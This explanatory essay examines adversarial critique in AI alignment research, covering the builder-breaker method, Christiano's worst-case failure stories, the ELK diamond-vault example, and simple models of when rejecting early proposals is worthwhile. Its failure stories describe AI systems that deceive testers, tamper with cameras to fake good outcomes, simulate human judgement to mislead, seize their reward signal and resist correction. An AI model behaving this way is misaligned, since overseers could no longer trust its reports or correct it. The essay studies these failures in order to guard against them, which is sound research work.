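# Adversarial critique in AI safety research and its effect on new ideas

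## What adversarial critique is, and the two errors it can make

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do what their makers intend. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from the news site Transformer, traces research on the problem to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago. Most academics regarded the subject as fringe until recently. Much of the work now takes place in AI companies and non-profits, and many researchers share results on web forums before, or instead of, writing a formal paper.

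Many alignment researchers test an idea by trying to break it as soon as someone proposes it. Adversarial critique is criticism whose stated aim is to find the flaw that defeats a proposal. In one version, a builder proposes a solution and a breaker looks for a case where it fails.

Researchers prize this skill partly because people may notice a safety plan's failure too late to repair it. In most technical fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that alignment work should concentrate on cases where this process fails, since people can probably fix the problems they can see. The process could fail because an AI system suddenly becomes far more capable, or because the system behaves well to deceive its testers. It can also fail with ordinary technology. Leaded petrol made engines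 run more smoothly, but revealing its harm would have taken a large test lasting decades. The essay describes a similar danger in the common method of training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, which removes the faults raters notice and favours the ones they overlook. This argument is about where to direct effort and leaves open how likely such failures are, so someone who expects most problems to give warning will see less need to find every flaw in advance.

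The other reason is that researchers have to argue for much of their work on paper before they can test it. They run experiments on existing models, but a plan for systems more capable than any that exist has to begin as an argument. Some of the work is entirely theoretical, such as mathematical accounts of agents or formal safety proofs. Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel (2026) call such foundational work "often difficult-to-evaluate" in *An alignment journal coming soon*. Criticism may be the only test available for a proposal that can't yet be tested by experiment.

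Alignment researchers borrowed part of the habit from computer security. Security mindset is the practice of asking how someone could make a system fail. Bruce Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008) contrasts this with the engineer's usual question of how to make it work. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) adds that a good designer removes assumptions instead of blocking attacks one at a time. For example, if a computer stores only a one-way scrambled form of each password, a thief who reads the file still cannot log in with what it contains. The alignment researcher Abram Demski points out in LessWrong's entry *Security Mindset* that finding flaws is only half of the skill, because without a positive argument that the system is safe, a team could keep patching holes forever.

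### What "harsh" can mean

People who complain about harsh criticism and people who defend it often have different things in mind. Critical comments can vary independently in how strict a standard they apply, how early they come, how hostile they sound, and whether the critic and the author share a goal.

A critique is stricter the less it takes to reject a proposal. Under the worst-case standard, any plausible counterexample (a described situation in which the proposal would fail), however unlikely, is enough to reject it. Under a looser standard, a failure counts only if it is probable enough to matter. The argument for strictness is that deliberate search can find failures that chance would almost never produce. Yudkowsky's dialogue imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. The number of possible inputs has about 2,400 digits, and a googol of them (1 followed by 100 zeros)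 make the program misbehave. Someone trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might find one. *AI safety mindset*, on the website Arbital, applies this to AI, where a system smarter than its designers may find ways of pursuing its objective that they did not foresee.

The timing of a critique is separate from its strictness, because a critic can apply the same strict test to a finished plan or an early sketch. An early objection may save months of work on a dead end. But the author hasn't yet had time to look for a repair, so a flaw in a sketch is weaker evidence about how the developed version would turn out.

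Tone is easy to notice and to mistake for strictness. A referee can be courteous and still apply a standard that almost nothing passes, and a rude comment may concern a trivial detail.

Adversarial critique can be friendly, with the critic attacking a proposal while hoping it survives. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) treats builder and breaker as partners in a cooperative game, since both want a plan that holds up. On this view, a good breaker looks for the counterexample that rules out as many similar proposals as possible, so that the builder learns the most from it. A critic who mainly wants to win the exchange has less reason to look for such a counterexample.

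Suppose an author proposes to make an AI model honest by having a second model grade its answers. One commenter writes, "This fails immediately. The model will learn to fool the grader, as anyone who had done the reading would know." Another writes, "I think the model would learn to fool the grader, and then the plan fails. Do you see a way to build a grader where that doesn't happen? I'd like this to work." Both commenters give the same counterexample, apply the same standard and reply on the same day. They differ in tone and in whether they seem to want the author to succeed. If the author abandons the plan after the first comment but would have repaired it after the second, the strict standard did not cause the loss.

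### Two errors and an unseen loss

Critique can lead people to drop a proposal that would have worked after development (a false rejection) or to keep one that nobody can make work (a false acceptance). In Demski's account, the builder is primarily responsible for avoiding false rejections and the breaker for avoiding false acceptances. This division of labour requires both to keep participating. If a discouraged builder stops answering objections, nobody is left to guard against false rejection.

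How much harm each error does depends on the stage at which it happens. If a company relied on a falsely accepted plan to control a powerful AI system, the harm could be permanent. If a researcher spends three more months on a rough idea that turns out to be hopeless, the researcher loses three months, because later checks can still catch the flaw. The danger of irreversible failure is therefore a strong reason to be severe with plans that are close to use, and a weaker reason to be severe with first drafts. It still matters for first drafts because researchers are few, and a flawed idea that has gathered followers may be hard to give up.

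Critique can also cause deterrence, the loss of proposals that are never made public because their authors expect harsh criticism. A made-up example shows why deterrence is so hard to study. Suppose researchers have 100 ideas, of which 5 would work after development. Fear of criticism keeps 10 of them private, including 1 of the workable ones. Critics then reject 83 of the 90 public proposals, including 1 workable one, and keep 7, of which 4 are unworkable. The 4 false acceptances will probably come to light as people develop them. The false rejection is one of 83 rejected proposals, and an investigator could find it only by developing them. The workable idea that stayed private appears in no record. Deterrence also has a benefit in this example, since it spared critics 9 bad proposals. But it helps overall only if the authors who keep quiet are mostly the ones with bad ideas, and some may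 keep quiet because they are timid.

The central question is whether harsh early criticism prevents enough false acceptances to justify the false rejections and deterrence it causes. A useful answer would also identify which features of the criticism help and which do harm, because a community can change the tone or timing of its criticism without lowering its standard.

### Where researchers publish and judge alignment ideas

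The venues differ in who may speak and how soon criticism arrives. LessWrong, which Transformer describes as a de facto gathering place for many alignment researchers, is open to anyone, but a member of the site's team reads each new user's first post or comment before it appears and may reject it. According to the announcement *[New] Rejected Content Section*, the grounds for rejection include muddled reasoning, AI material that is too elementary and failure to address earlier discussion. The team lists rejected contributions on a public page, usually with an explanation. The announcement also says that newcomers "shouldn't be very afraid to submit", since the worst outcome is now some feedback from the team instead of downvotes from many users. The moderators evidently thought that fear was keeping some people away, though they didn't estimate how many.

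The same team runs the Alignment Forum, launched in 2018 as a more selective venue that shares a database with LessWrong. Its user guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, put the membership in 2021 at about 50 to 100 people, who could post and comment without review. Working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify. Outsiders can submit a post or comment, and *This is how submissions work for non-members of the AI Alignment Forum* promises a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation for a refusal. Meanwhile the piece appears on LessWrong, where everyone can discuss it. Members can also promote comments from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, one user suspects that the selection still leaves out people who deserve a place, and someone involved in setting up the site replies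 that almost all the researchers consulted refused to join an open forum. Anyone who studies criticism only on the Alignment Forum can therefore miss objections that an author faced on LessWrong, because the Alignment Forum displays only comments from members and those that were accepted or promoted.

The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and funds much AI safety work. Anyone may post, comment and vote, although moderators check each newcomer's first contribution. According to *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026), most first posts other than spam go on the front page, while a minority go to a less visible personal blog. The forum regulates the tone of criticism more openly than its strictness. In *New? Start here*, Toby Tremlett (2026) asks users to rebut points "kindly" and warns that moderators will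 step in when commenters get rude, but this rule still allows thorough criticism of a proposal if it is polite.

Researchers also post papers to arXiv, a public repository for work that need not have been peer reviewed. According to Library Learning Space (2026), first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field since January 2026. Previously, an email address from a reputable institution was enough. Endorsers check that a paper suits the subject area but do not vouch for its correctness. A rule that arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) matters more for untested ideas. Computer science position papers and review articles must pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. An alignment proposal that consists of argument without experiments may count as a position paper, and would then have to pass peer review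 before it could appear on arXiv.

Conference organisers and journal editors choose who reviews a paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. *An alignment journal features and policies* (2026), which sets out plans for a new journal in the field, complains that machine learning conferences rely on rushed and weakly motivated reviewers and put too much weight on short-term capabilities, and that traditional journals often do not know the alignment literature. Informal online venues are fast, but often only the most popular work gets deep expert review there, so an idea on a forum can fail through neglect as well as attack. The planned journal would keep review discussions confidential because its founders believe that public review makes authors and reviewers less honest and more combative.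 The founders have an interest in the comparison because they are proposing an alternative, and they give no data to support it.

Outsiders usually see neither the drafts of research done inside AI companies nor the criticism of them. One anonymous former employee of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before publication. According to this single account, most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, and few were about its merit. The former employee said staff who expected a refusal asked themselves, "Why would I pour all this time into it?" This is close to deterrence, except that it stops projects before they start and the feared objection is about the company's image.

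### Kinds of evidence

There is little direct evidence from alignment, so an answer has to draw on several kinds of material. Arguments and mathematical models can show when early rejection would be worthwhile, but their results depend on quantities that nobody has measured for alignment, such as the share of rough ideas that would work if developed. Records of contests and past proposals come from the field itself, but they cover few cases and seldom show whether a rejected idea would have succeeded. Authors, critics and moderators can report how criticism affected them or what they meant by it, though people who left quietly are missing from those accounts, and an author's hurt feelings do not show that the idea was good.

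Controlled experiments on groups are better at isolating causes because the experimenter decides who receives criticism. But they usually involve people working briefly on tasks much simpler than alignment research. Peer review data cover thousands of decisions and sometimes allow researchers to track rejected papers to publication elsewhere. But those papers were finished before anyone reviewed them, and citations, the usual measure of their later success, reflect attention and not necessarily whether a paper was right.

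## The builder-breaker method and the arguments over it

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described his way of testing alignment ideas in *My research methodology* (2021). He wants to prevent what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a training method produces such a system depends largely on facts that researchers don't yet know, such as what neural networks learn and how they change as they grow. Christiano wants a method that works whatever those facts turn out to be, so he looks for a training algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment. The algorithm must also be competitive, meaning that training a system with it costs little more than training a similar system without the safeguard.

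### How the method works

Christiano alternates between thinking of an algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. His first example is a simple way to train an AI on human judgement. One model predicts what a set of cameras will show after a series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The system then searches for actions that lead to highly rated videos.

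In the failure story, the predictive model captures more about the world than the raters can understand. Some plans involve gaining influence in ways the raters can't see, then using it to make the cameras show a false scene that looks better than any real outcome. The search picks one of these plans. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain, and that it might take a long time. He still ruled the algorithm out as a worst-case solution because nothing in the story contradicted what he knew about the world. AI companies have continued to train models on human ratings even though the idea failed this test.

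Christiano then adds detail to a failure story to see whether it still makes sense. For example, the AI might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Sometimes the story stops making sense, as happened when he examined imitative generalisation, a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand and that also predicts the data well. In his first failure story, the AI simulated the world atom by atom and read the camera data straight off the simulation, so familiar concepts such as objects and people added nothing to its predictions. This was impossible because the computer would have had to simulate itself in full detail. But he found that a less detailed model could cause the same problem if it was still alien to people, and he went back to improving or replacing the proposal.

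He adds detail to algorithms too. He starts with a broad class of algorithms and tries to find one failure story that breaks all of them. If he can't, he makes the proposal more specific, which makes it easier to attack. When every algorithm he has looks bound to fail, he studies the failure stories and tries to design one that avoids them. If he can't think of a new algorithm, he goes back to the stories and looks for contradictions. He may also add an explicit assumption about the world that makes alignment possible, and discard the stories that violate it.

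The work can end well in two ways. Researchers may arrive at a precise algorithm for which they can't find a failure story, which they should then implement and test. Or they may combine many failure stories into a general account of why the task could be impossible. Christiano counts the second outcome as a kind of victory because it would show the fundamental difficulty, or which facts about the world any working approach must rely on.

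### Why Christiano prefers the worst case

Christiano thinks research aimed at worst-case solutions may be easier to do, even though such solutions are harder to find than ones that usually work. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail often takes less time than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can also study simple or extreme cases, since an algorithm that must always work has to work in those too. If they have considered a very wide range of failures, the result has a good chance of working for future AI, even though they don't know what that AI will look like.

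Many people doubt the value of the simple cases. A real neural network would not learn to simulate physics at a low level or deduce everything from a list of axioms, as the networks in some of Christiano's stories do. Christiano replies that powerful models' thinking will probably include similar steps, and that a technique that fails on simple thinking is unlikely to succeed on complicated thinking. He had seen no alignment scheme that relied on a model being messy. His reply supports using the stories to test a general solution, but it gives less reason to reject a technique meant only for the networks that people actually train.

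Christiano guessed there was a 25 to 50% chance of finding a strategy that looks as if it works, meaning that nobody can come up with a plausible story of how it fails. He attributed his optimism that such a strategy exists largely to "a soup of optimistic intuitions". He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical research to proceed in parallel. Even if the theory succeeded, he expected the practical work to be orders of magnitude larger.

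Christiano's estimate is about passing the test, not about whether alignment turns out well. In the comments, he attributed more of his general optimism to the chance that "winging it" would work until early AI systems had changed the whole situation. By his own account, then, methods that fail the worst-case standard might work for a crucial period. Someone who used the standard to decide which methods deserve any work at all could wrongly reject some in ways Christiano would not endorse.

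How many proposals fail depends on which failure stories count as plausible. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the approach but asked how Christiano could tell when a story was compelling enough to send him back to look for algorithms. Shah's example was iterated amplification, a plan to train strong AI systems with the help of weaker assistants that break a hard question into easier pieces. Some people had objected early on that it would struggle to translate between two languages if the humans involved knew only one. Shah thought that a later objection, which Christiano treated as a serious failure story, was mostly a clearer and more general version of the same point, and he asked what had changed.

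Christiano answered that he considers a story plausible until someone proves it implausible, "so I have a pretty low bar". But he also said that he had probably always been able to tell some story about how iterated amplification might fail. Until mid-2017 he still thought something like it could work without too many big changes. He saw no clean line between changing an algorithm heavily and replacing it. A failure story could therefore be good enough to rule out the current version of a proposal without being a reason to abandon the underlying idea.

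Another commenter pointed out that a loose standard of plausibility would count almost any logically possible failure, while a strict one would turn the method into a search for likely failures. Christiano was content to leave the standard vague. He wanted researchers to keep going until even the most plausible remaining failure was obviously implausible. He compared this to the early days of cryptography, when researchers could tell stories about how someone might learn a secret before they had formal definitions of security. He acknowledged that the comparison is limited, because nobody can specify everything in a story about the world the way a computer scientist can specify every point and connection in a difficult graph. Two competent breakers may therefore disagree about whether a proposal has failed and have no definition to settle it.

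### A worked example: the guarded vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) presented the method as a game between a builder and a breaker. They applied it to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI model to report truthfully what it knows, even where people cannot check its answers.

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and many moving parts, and an AI system operates it because the owner doesn't know how. Part of the system, the predictor, takes in the camera's view and a possible series of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. People judge whether the resulting videos look good, and the system learns to choose actions that lead to good-looking videos. The danger is that some actions may let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or may tamper with the camera, while the video still shows a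 diamond on its pedestal.

To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering that produces it. To try to get at this hidden information, the researchers add a second output to the model, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The builder moves first and proposes to train the reporter on easy cases. In these cases a weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything that happens and be confident of the right answers. Some cases include tampering, but only of an obvious kind. The builder hopes that a reporter that learns to answer honestly here will also answer honestly when a stronger AI does things that people can't follow.

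The breaker then describes a situation in which this could fail. In it, the predictor and people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables and the probabilities that link them, but their networks differ. The predictor's network might record what is at each point in space, while a person's contains a simple variable for where the diamond is. The builder says the reporter should learn to translate the predictor's variables into the person's and answer from those. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

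The breaker's counterexample is a different reporter, the human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the actions and gives that as its answer. In the training cases people always reach the right conclusion, so the human simulator gives the same answers as the honest reporter, the direct translator, and scores equally well. Once the stronger AI tampers with the camera in a way that people wouldn't notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

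The builder may then dispute the story by asking for more detail, looking for an inconsistency, or arguing that training would produce the direct translator after all. If the objection succeeds, the breaker has to find another counterexample. Here the authors could not say which reporter training would produce, and they treated that uncertainty as enough to defeat the strategy.

The builder next tries to get better labels. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool people who are watching, and then answers the questions. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer who checks only 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives a wrong answer during training and loses points, while the direct translator answers correctly.

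In response, the breaker imagines a reporter that reasons with human concepts but far more thoroughly than the observer. It checks for all 100 weaknesses, finds number 9 and gets the training case right, so the new data that ruled out the earlier bad reporter doesn't rule out this one. Later the vault's AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows, and the reporter misses it because no human concept corresponds to it.

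Further rounds follow the same pattern. The builder suggests using AI assistants to help people understand the world better, and the breaker answers that teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take much more computing power than training the predictor, which would make the strategy uncompetitive. The builder then turns to imitative generalisation to avoid that extra computation, and the breaker points out that the best predictive model might contain no familiar concepts, such as diamonds or robbers. Each counterexample shows why one repair is insufficient and gives the builder a more specific problem. ARC later invited the public to play the builder, offering prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed strategies.

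The worst case in this method is the worst one that the players accept as relevant. To win, the breaker must show that the model understands the question, has the information to answer it correctly and still gives an unambiguously wrong answer. The authors also set aside some artificial cases, such as a reporter that answers honestly except in 2022, when it always says "banana", because they expect ordinary training techniques to prevent them.

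Christiano and colleagues used counterexamples to decide what still needed solving, but they thought a defeated proposal could offer partial protection. In practice, they recommended combining many of the defeated techniques and pushing methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, as far as possible. They thought this combination might plausibly work for straightforward cases of ELK, but expected it to break down for sufficiently large models that had learned to search internally for good plans.

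### Demski's cooperative version

Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes a cooperative game that keeps the two roles but doesn't require the worst-case standard. The builder may argue that a plan will probably work, and the breaker must then find a failure that is likely enough to matter. Suppose the builder assumes that at least one of several coin flips will come up heads, and the breaker answers that they could all come up tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is about one in a thousand, which might be too high if failure would be catastrophic, but with billions of coins the builder can safely ignore it. The breaker can reply that one improbable counterexample suggests many others like it, which together may be too probable to dismiss.

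A breaker can attack an assumption by showing that it might be false, or attack the reasoning by describing a case that satisfies every assumption and still ends badly. The builder responds by filling the gap or stating a further assumption. Over time this should produce a plan with few assumptions, all of them explicit and plausible.

Wireheading, where an AI seizes control of the signal that rewards it, is the clearest illustration of Demski's advice to look for broad counterexamples. Demski says the breaker's point is that the reward signal can't rule out wireheading, though a newcomer might conclude from the literature that alignment researchers confidently expect trained systems to do it. Any feedback that fits the behaviour people want also fits the goal of getting good feedback. The human simulator in the vault is another example of this problem. Someone who understands the general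 problem can check a new proposal against it in minutes, without waiting for a critic to find a fresh objection.

The general form also shows when a repair is incomplete. One proposal lets people give feedback on imagined situations, so they can mark an AI's tampering with its own reward as bad before it happens. Demski considers this significant progress. But if people in some other situation provide the judgements, the AI might try to manipulate those people instead, so the builder would still have a problem to solve.

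He also distinguishes early play, when plans and objections are informal, from late play, when both become technical. If the breaker can raise only a small technical objection to a rough plan, that is usually good news for the builder, because a breaker who saw that the whole plan was doomed should have said why. If the breaker has only a vague feeling of doom, the technical objections are still useful, whether or not the feeling turns out to be right. This gives the breaker a reason to state the largest objection first and helps the builder tell a fatal flaw from a request for more detail.

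### Turner's objection and what the two agreed on

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, objected in the comments that the method encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Each counterexample rules out simple approaches and pushes the builder towards more elaborate ones, so after several rounds the builder may be working on a strange plan to avoid problems that would never have arisen.

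In Turner's example, a network first learns by predicting and imitating data, and developers then reward it for approaching a diamond. A breaker says that the network might come to pursue the reward itself. Turner thought the outcome would depend on details of the training. If the first updates strengthened the network's existing concept of a diamond, they might leave little pressure for it to develop a concept of the training process. He admitted that this argument could be wrong, but he objected that people hear the breaker's story and conclude that basic reinforcement learning (training by reward) won't work, instead of asking which conditions would make the story true or false.

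Turner distinguished choosing a plan from deciding what to study. If developers had to commit to a plan tomorrow, they should add up the current probabilities of failure. But researchers with time to learn more don't have to treat their present uncertainty as fixed. He suggested taking a network trained by imitation, locating the concepts that influence its decisions, and watching how further training with rewards connects to them. Such an experiment could show that the simple plan was more promising than it looked, which a builder who had already moved on to a complicated alternative would never find out.

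Demski replied that the builder can answer a counterexample with the kind of argument Turner had just given. Builder-breaker should work like a search through many possibilities, where people examine promising ones more closely and return to neglected ones when they get stuck. If someone treats every counterexample as final and never goes back, the problem might be how they use the method. If the dispute depends on an assumption that an experiment can check, the builder can run the experiment next.

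Turner accepted much of this. He wrote a short imaginary exchange in which the builder called a danger improbable and the breaker asked about the exact training algorithm, and he agreed that such a conversation seemed productive. He said he hadn't been separating the ideal process from the process "as TurnTrout believes it to be usually practiced", and that he should direct his criticism at the second. He was relying on an imperfect memory of his own experience and did not accuse Demski in particular of using the method badly. They agreed that the method as designed allows the answers Turner wanted to give, but their discussion contains no evidence about how often people give such answers in practice, or how often those answers are considered.

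Demski and Turner still disagreed about what experiments can show. Demski admitted to a bias against empirical answers, because he didn't see how to generalise with confidence from present systems to far more capable ones. He compared this to learning about the land beyond a hill by looking only at the near side. He argued that a large enough network might contain the beginnings of both the desired goal and the undesired one before any training with rewards, so training would have to distinguish between them. Turner expected the early updates to favour simpler features that have nothing to do with modelling the training process. He added that Demski's argument, if correct, would count against every way of scoring a network's behaviour, even a perfect one.

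Demski said he would change his mind if someone found a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded networks that model their own training. As far as he knew, people had tried to show this and failed. The disagreement affects how much the builder gains from being allowed to run tests. If evidence from current models applies to later ones, a test can save a proposal from a bad counterexample. Otherwise, the breaker can accept the result and raise the same objection about the next generation of systems.

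At least one teaching exercise shows how the narrower habit could arise. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023), published on the EA Forum, asks participants to propose a plan for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, and then to break it. The breaking phase ends when they are "a lot more pessimistic about the proposal" than at the start. In its example, someone proposes an AGI that only answers questions, and the breaker points out that a rival laboratory might release a more dangerous system six months later. Participants may stay optimistic about the general idea, which guards against abandoning it too soon. But because the phase ends with pessimism about the specific proposal, a participant who searched hard and found the plan stronger than expected would seem not to have finished.

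### Productive mistakes

Turner worried that people drop good ideas because of improbable dangers. *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, an essay Adam Shimi (2022) wrote for the alignment company Conjecture, instead defends ideas whose flaws are real. Shimi would not have bet on any existing alignment proposal, but he thought the field was making progress, because research usually advances through ideas that are only partly right.

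Shimi's examples come from the history of science. Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves round the Sun at first predicted observations less well than the older theory. Several approaches in chemistry each captured only part of the truth about molecules before chemists combined them. The phrase about mistakes comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". Shimi also borrows the investor Paul Graham's suggestion that people who hear a feeble-sounding idea for a company should try to work out what great company it could become.

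He applied this to alignment by naming both a doubt and a benefit for each of several research programmes. He disagreed with ELK's constraints, its statement of the problem and every solution it proposed, but he thought it had produced valuable discussion by pushing people either to solve the problem or to explain why they couldn't. He expected to keep criticising these programmes, and expected many of them to change direction or end, but he rejected the argument that nobody should work on something because it will not solve alignment.

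One commenter mostly agreed but questioned the use of history. Many great ideas looked like garbage at first, the commenter wrote, but "a lot of garbage initially looked like garbage too". Shimi had already conceded that most unusual ideas would be worthless. The commenter wanted to know what the hidden good ones had in common, such as whether people could have recognised them at the time or whether they came from particular processes or environments. Without such a sign, the examples show that some successful ideas looked bad early on, but not what share of bad-looking ideas succeeded. A critic deciding how severely to judge a new proposal needs to know that share, and histories of science seldom record the failures needed to calculate it.

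The commenter also noticed that most of Shimi's successes did not have to solve a problem chosen in advance. A failed idea in chemistry may prove useful for some other question, and historians will count it as a productive mistake. Alignment researchers need ideas that help with alignment, so fewer of their mistakes will be useful. A second commenter argued that some problems have no solution, as mathematicians showed for the general fifth-degree equation, and that at least a few people should try to prove that alignment is one of them. That commenter said Shimi was open to such work. Christiano's method already allows for it, since a convincing argument for impossibility is one of its two stopping points.

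Christiano also uses each failed proposal to design the next algorithm, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. They differ over how much to develop an idea after someone has found a flaw in it. Christiano usually wants to know quickly whether the idea can survive in the worst case. Shimi would have someone keep working on it for the part that may be right, even when the rest will have to be discarded. Neither gives a rule for telling when that extra work is no longer worthwhile.

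### Recent versions

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, TsviBT (2025) describes builder-breaker as a central example of alternating between generating ideas freely and cutting them back. TsviBT recommends doing this five or ten times as much as one otherwise would. A researcher would break five proposals, do something else for a while, then invent and break one or two more. TsviBT also advises beginners to work mostly on complete plans for safe AGI, because someone who studies only a component may not notice that the plan has moved the hard part of the problem somewhere else.

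TsviBT also recommends drawing very broad lessons from a failure, such as "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then looking for counterexamples to the lesson. This reverses the usual game and gives some protection against false rejection, because a rule that excludes many proposals gets the same scrutiny as the proposals themselves. The essay adds that doubting ideas thoroughly doesn't mean crushing fragile new ones, but it doesn't explain how to avoid crushing them. It gives no evidence for this advice, which rests on about ten years spent on the problem and some mentoring whose success the author calls unknown.

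*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) includes an experimental version of the method, called alignment stress tests. Researchers start with the argument that a scheme is safe, identify a property the argument depends on, and test whether that property holds, including in the worst situations they can devise. They may choose any detail that the argument leaves open. The tests are better at exposing weaknesses than at guaranteeing safety, because researchers who find no counterexample may have missed a method of attack. The tests give the builder something Turner wanted, because the dispute can depend on what a system does as well as on whether a story sounds plausible.

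Some researchers have handed part of the work to AI systems. *Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures* (2026) has several AI models discuss a single alignment proposal, on the grounds that a one-off assessment can't show how a proposal holds up under sustained criticism and refinement. The proposal treats alignment as a matter of the relationship between people and AI, and borrows from theories of negotiation and non-violence. The test includes improving the proposal, not just searching for a fatal flaw.

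*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents work by trial and measurement. The agents receive a description of a specific fault in a model and write programs to train it away. Each attempt gets one graphics processor and roughly 30 minutes of training. The agents post their results and code to a shared forum, where they can extend each other's work, and a leaderboard ranks every method by its benchmark scores. The researchers also hold back another benchmark, which they never mention in the agents' instructions.

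This weakens one of Christiano's reasons for starting on paper. In 2021 he argued that thinking of a failure story was often quicker than finding out how an algorithm behaves. When an agent can try a method in half an hour, rejecting it beforehand saves little time, and researchers can test a doubtful idea before arguing about it. But the agents work on faults that people have already identified and can measure. A reporter that simulates human judgement would score perfectly on any benchmark whose answers come from people who had been fooled, so for that kind of failure someone still has to think of the counterexample.

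## Models of early rejection in a research community

A builder who hears a serious objection must decide whether to drop the idea or keep working on it. The decision depends partly on how often good ideas attract similar objections. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much this frequency matters.

### How much an objection should count

Let r be the share of proposals that researchers could make work. Let f be the chance that a workable proposal draws an objection that looks fatal, and h the same chance for a hopeless one. After such an objection, the probability that the proposal is workable is

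rf / (rf + (1 − r)h)

Here rf is the share of all proposals that are workable and draw an objection, and the expression in brackets is the share of all proposals that draw an objection.

Suppose critics look at 100 proposals, of which 5 are workable (all numbers here are invented). If they find an objection that looks fatal to 60% of the workable proposals and 95% of the hopeless ones, they object to 3 workable proposals and about 90 hopeless ones. A proposal that has drawn such an objection then has a 3.2% chance of being workable, down from 5%. If critics objected to only 10% of the workable proposals, that chance would be about 0.6%.

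The table shows how the results change with f. In every row, 5% of proposals are workable and critics object to 95% of the hopeless ones.

| Chance that a workable proposal draws an objection (f) | Chance that a proposal is workable after an objection | Chance that it is workable if nobody finds one | Workable proposals that draw an objection, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 49% | 0.5 |
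| 60% | 3.2% | 30% | 3 |
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 4.75 |

In the bottom row, critics can break almost any proposal, so breaking a particular one gives no information about it. Early sketches may be close to this case because they lack the details that would answer an objection. The worst-case standard also makes proposals easier to break. Christiano could probably have described a way for iterated amplification to fail even while he still had hopes for it.

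The same criticism can still help a lot in choosing what to work on. In the middle row, critics find no fatal objection to 2 workable proposals and about 5 hopeless ones. Nearly a third of these survivors are workable, compared with a twentieth of the original pool. Surviving multiplies the odds that a proposal is workable by eight, while a fatal objection reduces them by only about a third. A researcher with time for a few projects should therefore start with the survivors, but has much weaker grounds for believing the rest are worthless.

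If five critics worked independently and each found a different apparently fatal flaw, the chance in the middle row would drop to about 0.5%. But critics who have read the same essays tend to look for the same flaws, and an author learns little more from hearing an objection five times than from hearing it once.

### When a proposal is worth developing

Let p be the probability that a proposal is workable, V the value of having it work, and c the cost of developing it far enough to find out. Development is worthwhile when pV is greater than c. At the original probability of 5%, V must be more than 20 times c. After an objection that lowers the probability to 3.2%, V must be more than 31 times c. The objection should therefore change the decision only for proposals whose value is between 20 and 31 times their cost. Where critics rarely condemn workable ideas, an objection raises the threshold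 to about 180 times the cost, so it should change many more decisions.

Revisiting a rejected proposal also takes time that a researcher could spend on other work. When a field has many promising proposals that have survived critique and few people to develop them, researchers would be right to leave most rejected proposals alone, even if some would work. With more researchers, or with tests that take fewer resources, of the kind AI agents can now run, they could go back to them.

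This condition assumes that development will expose a hopeless proposal. If a hopeless proposal has a chance e of passing every later check, and relying on it would do harm H, development is worthwhile only when pV is greater than c + (1 − p)eH. For example, a proposal with a 3.2% chance of working, a cost of 1 and a value of 50 has an expected value of 1.6, so it is worth developing if the later checks are perfect. But if a hopeless proposal has a one in a thousand chance of passing them and doing harm of 1,000, the cost plus the expected harm is almost 2, and development is no longer worthwhile. Someone who distrusts the later checks therefore has a good reason to be strict early.

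The builder can also try a quick repair before abandoning a proposal or developing it fully. This is one way to avoid false rejections, the job Demski gives the builder. Suppose a week's work finds a convincing repair for half of the workable proposals that drew objections, and a repair that only looks convincing for 5% of the hopeless ones. About six of the 93 proposals would be revived, and a quarter of those would be workable, compared with 3.2% of the original 93. But it would take 93 weeks to recover one or two workable ideas. Authors may be willing to spend a week on their own proposals when nobody else would, so discouraging them would mean fewer repairs are tried.

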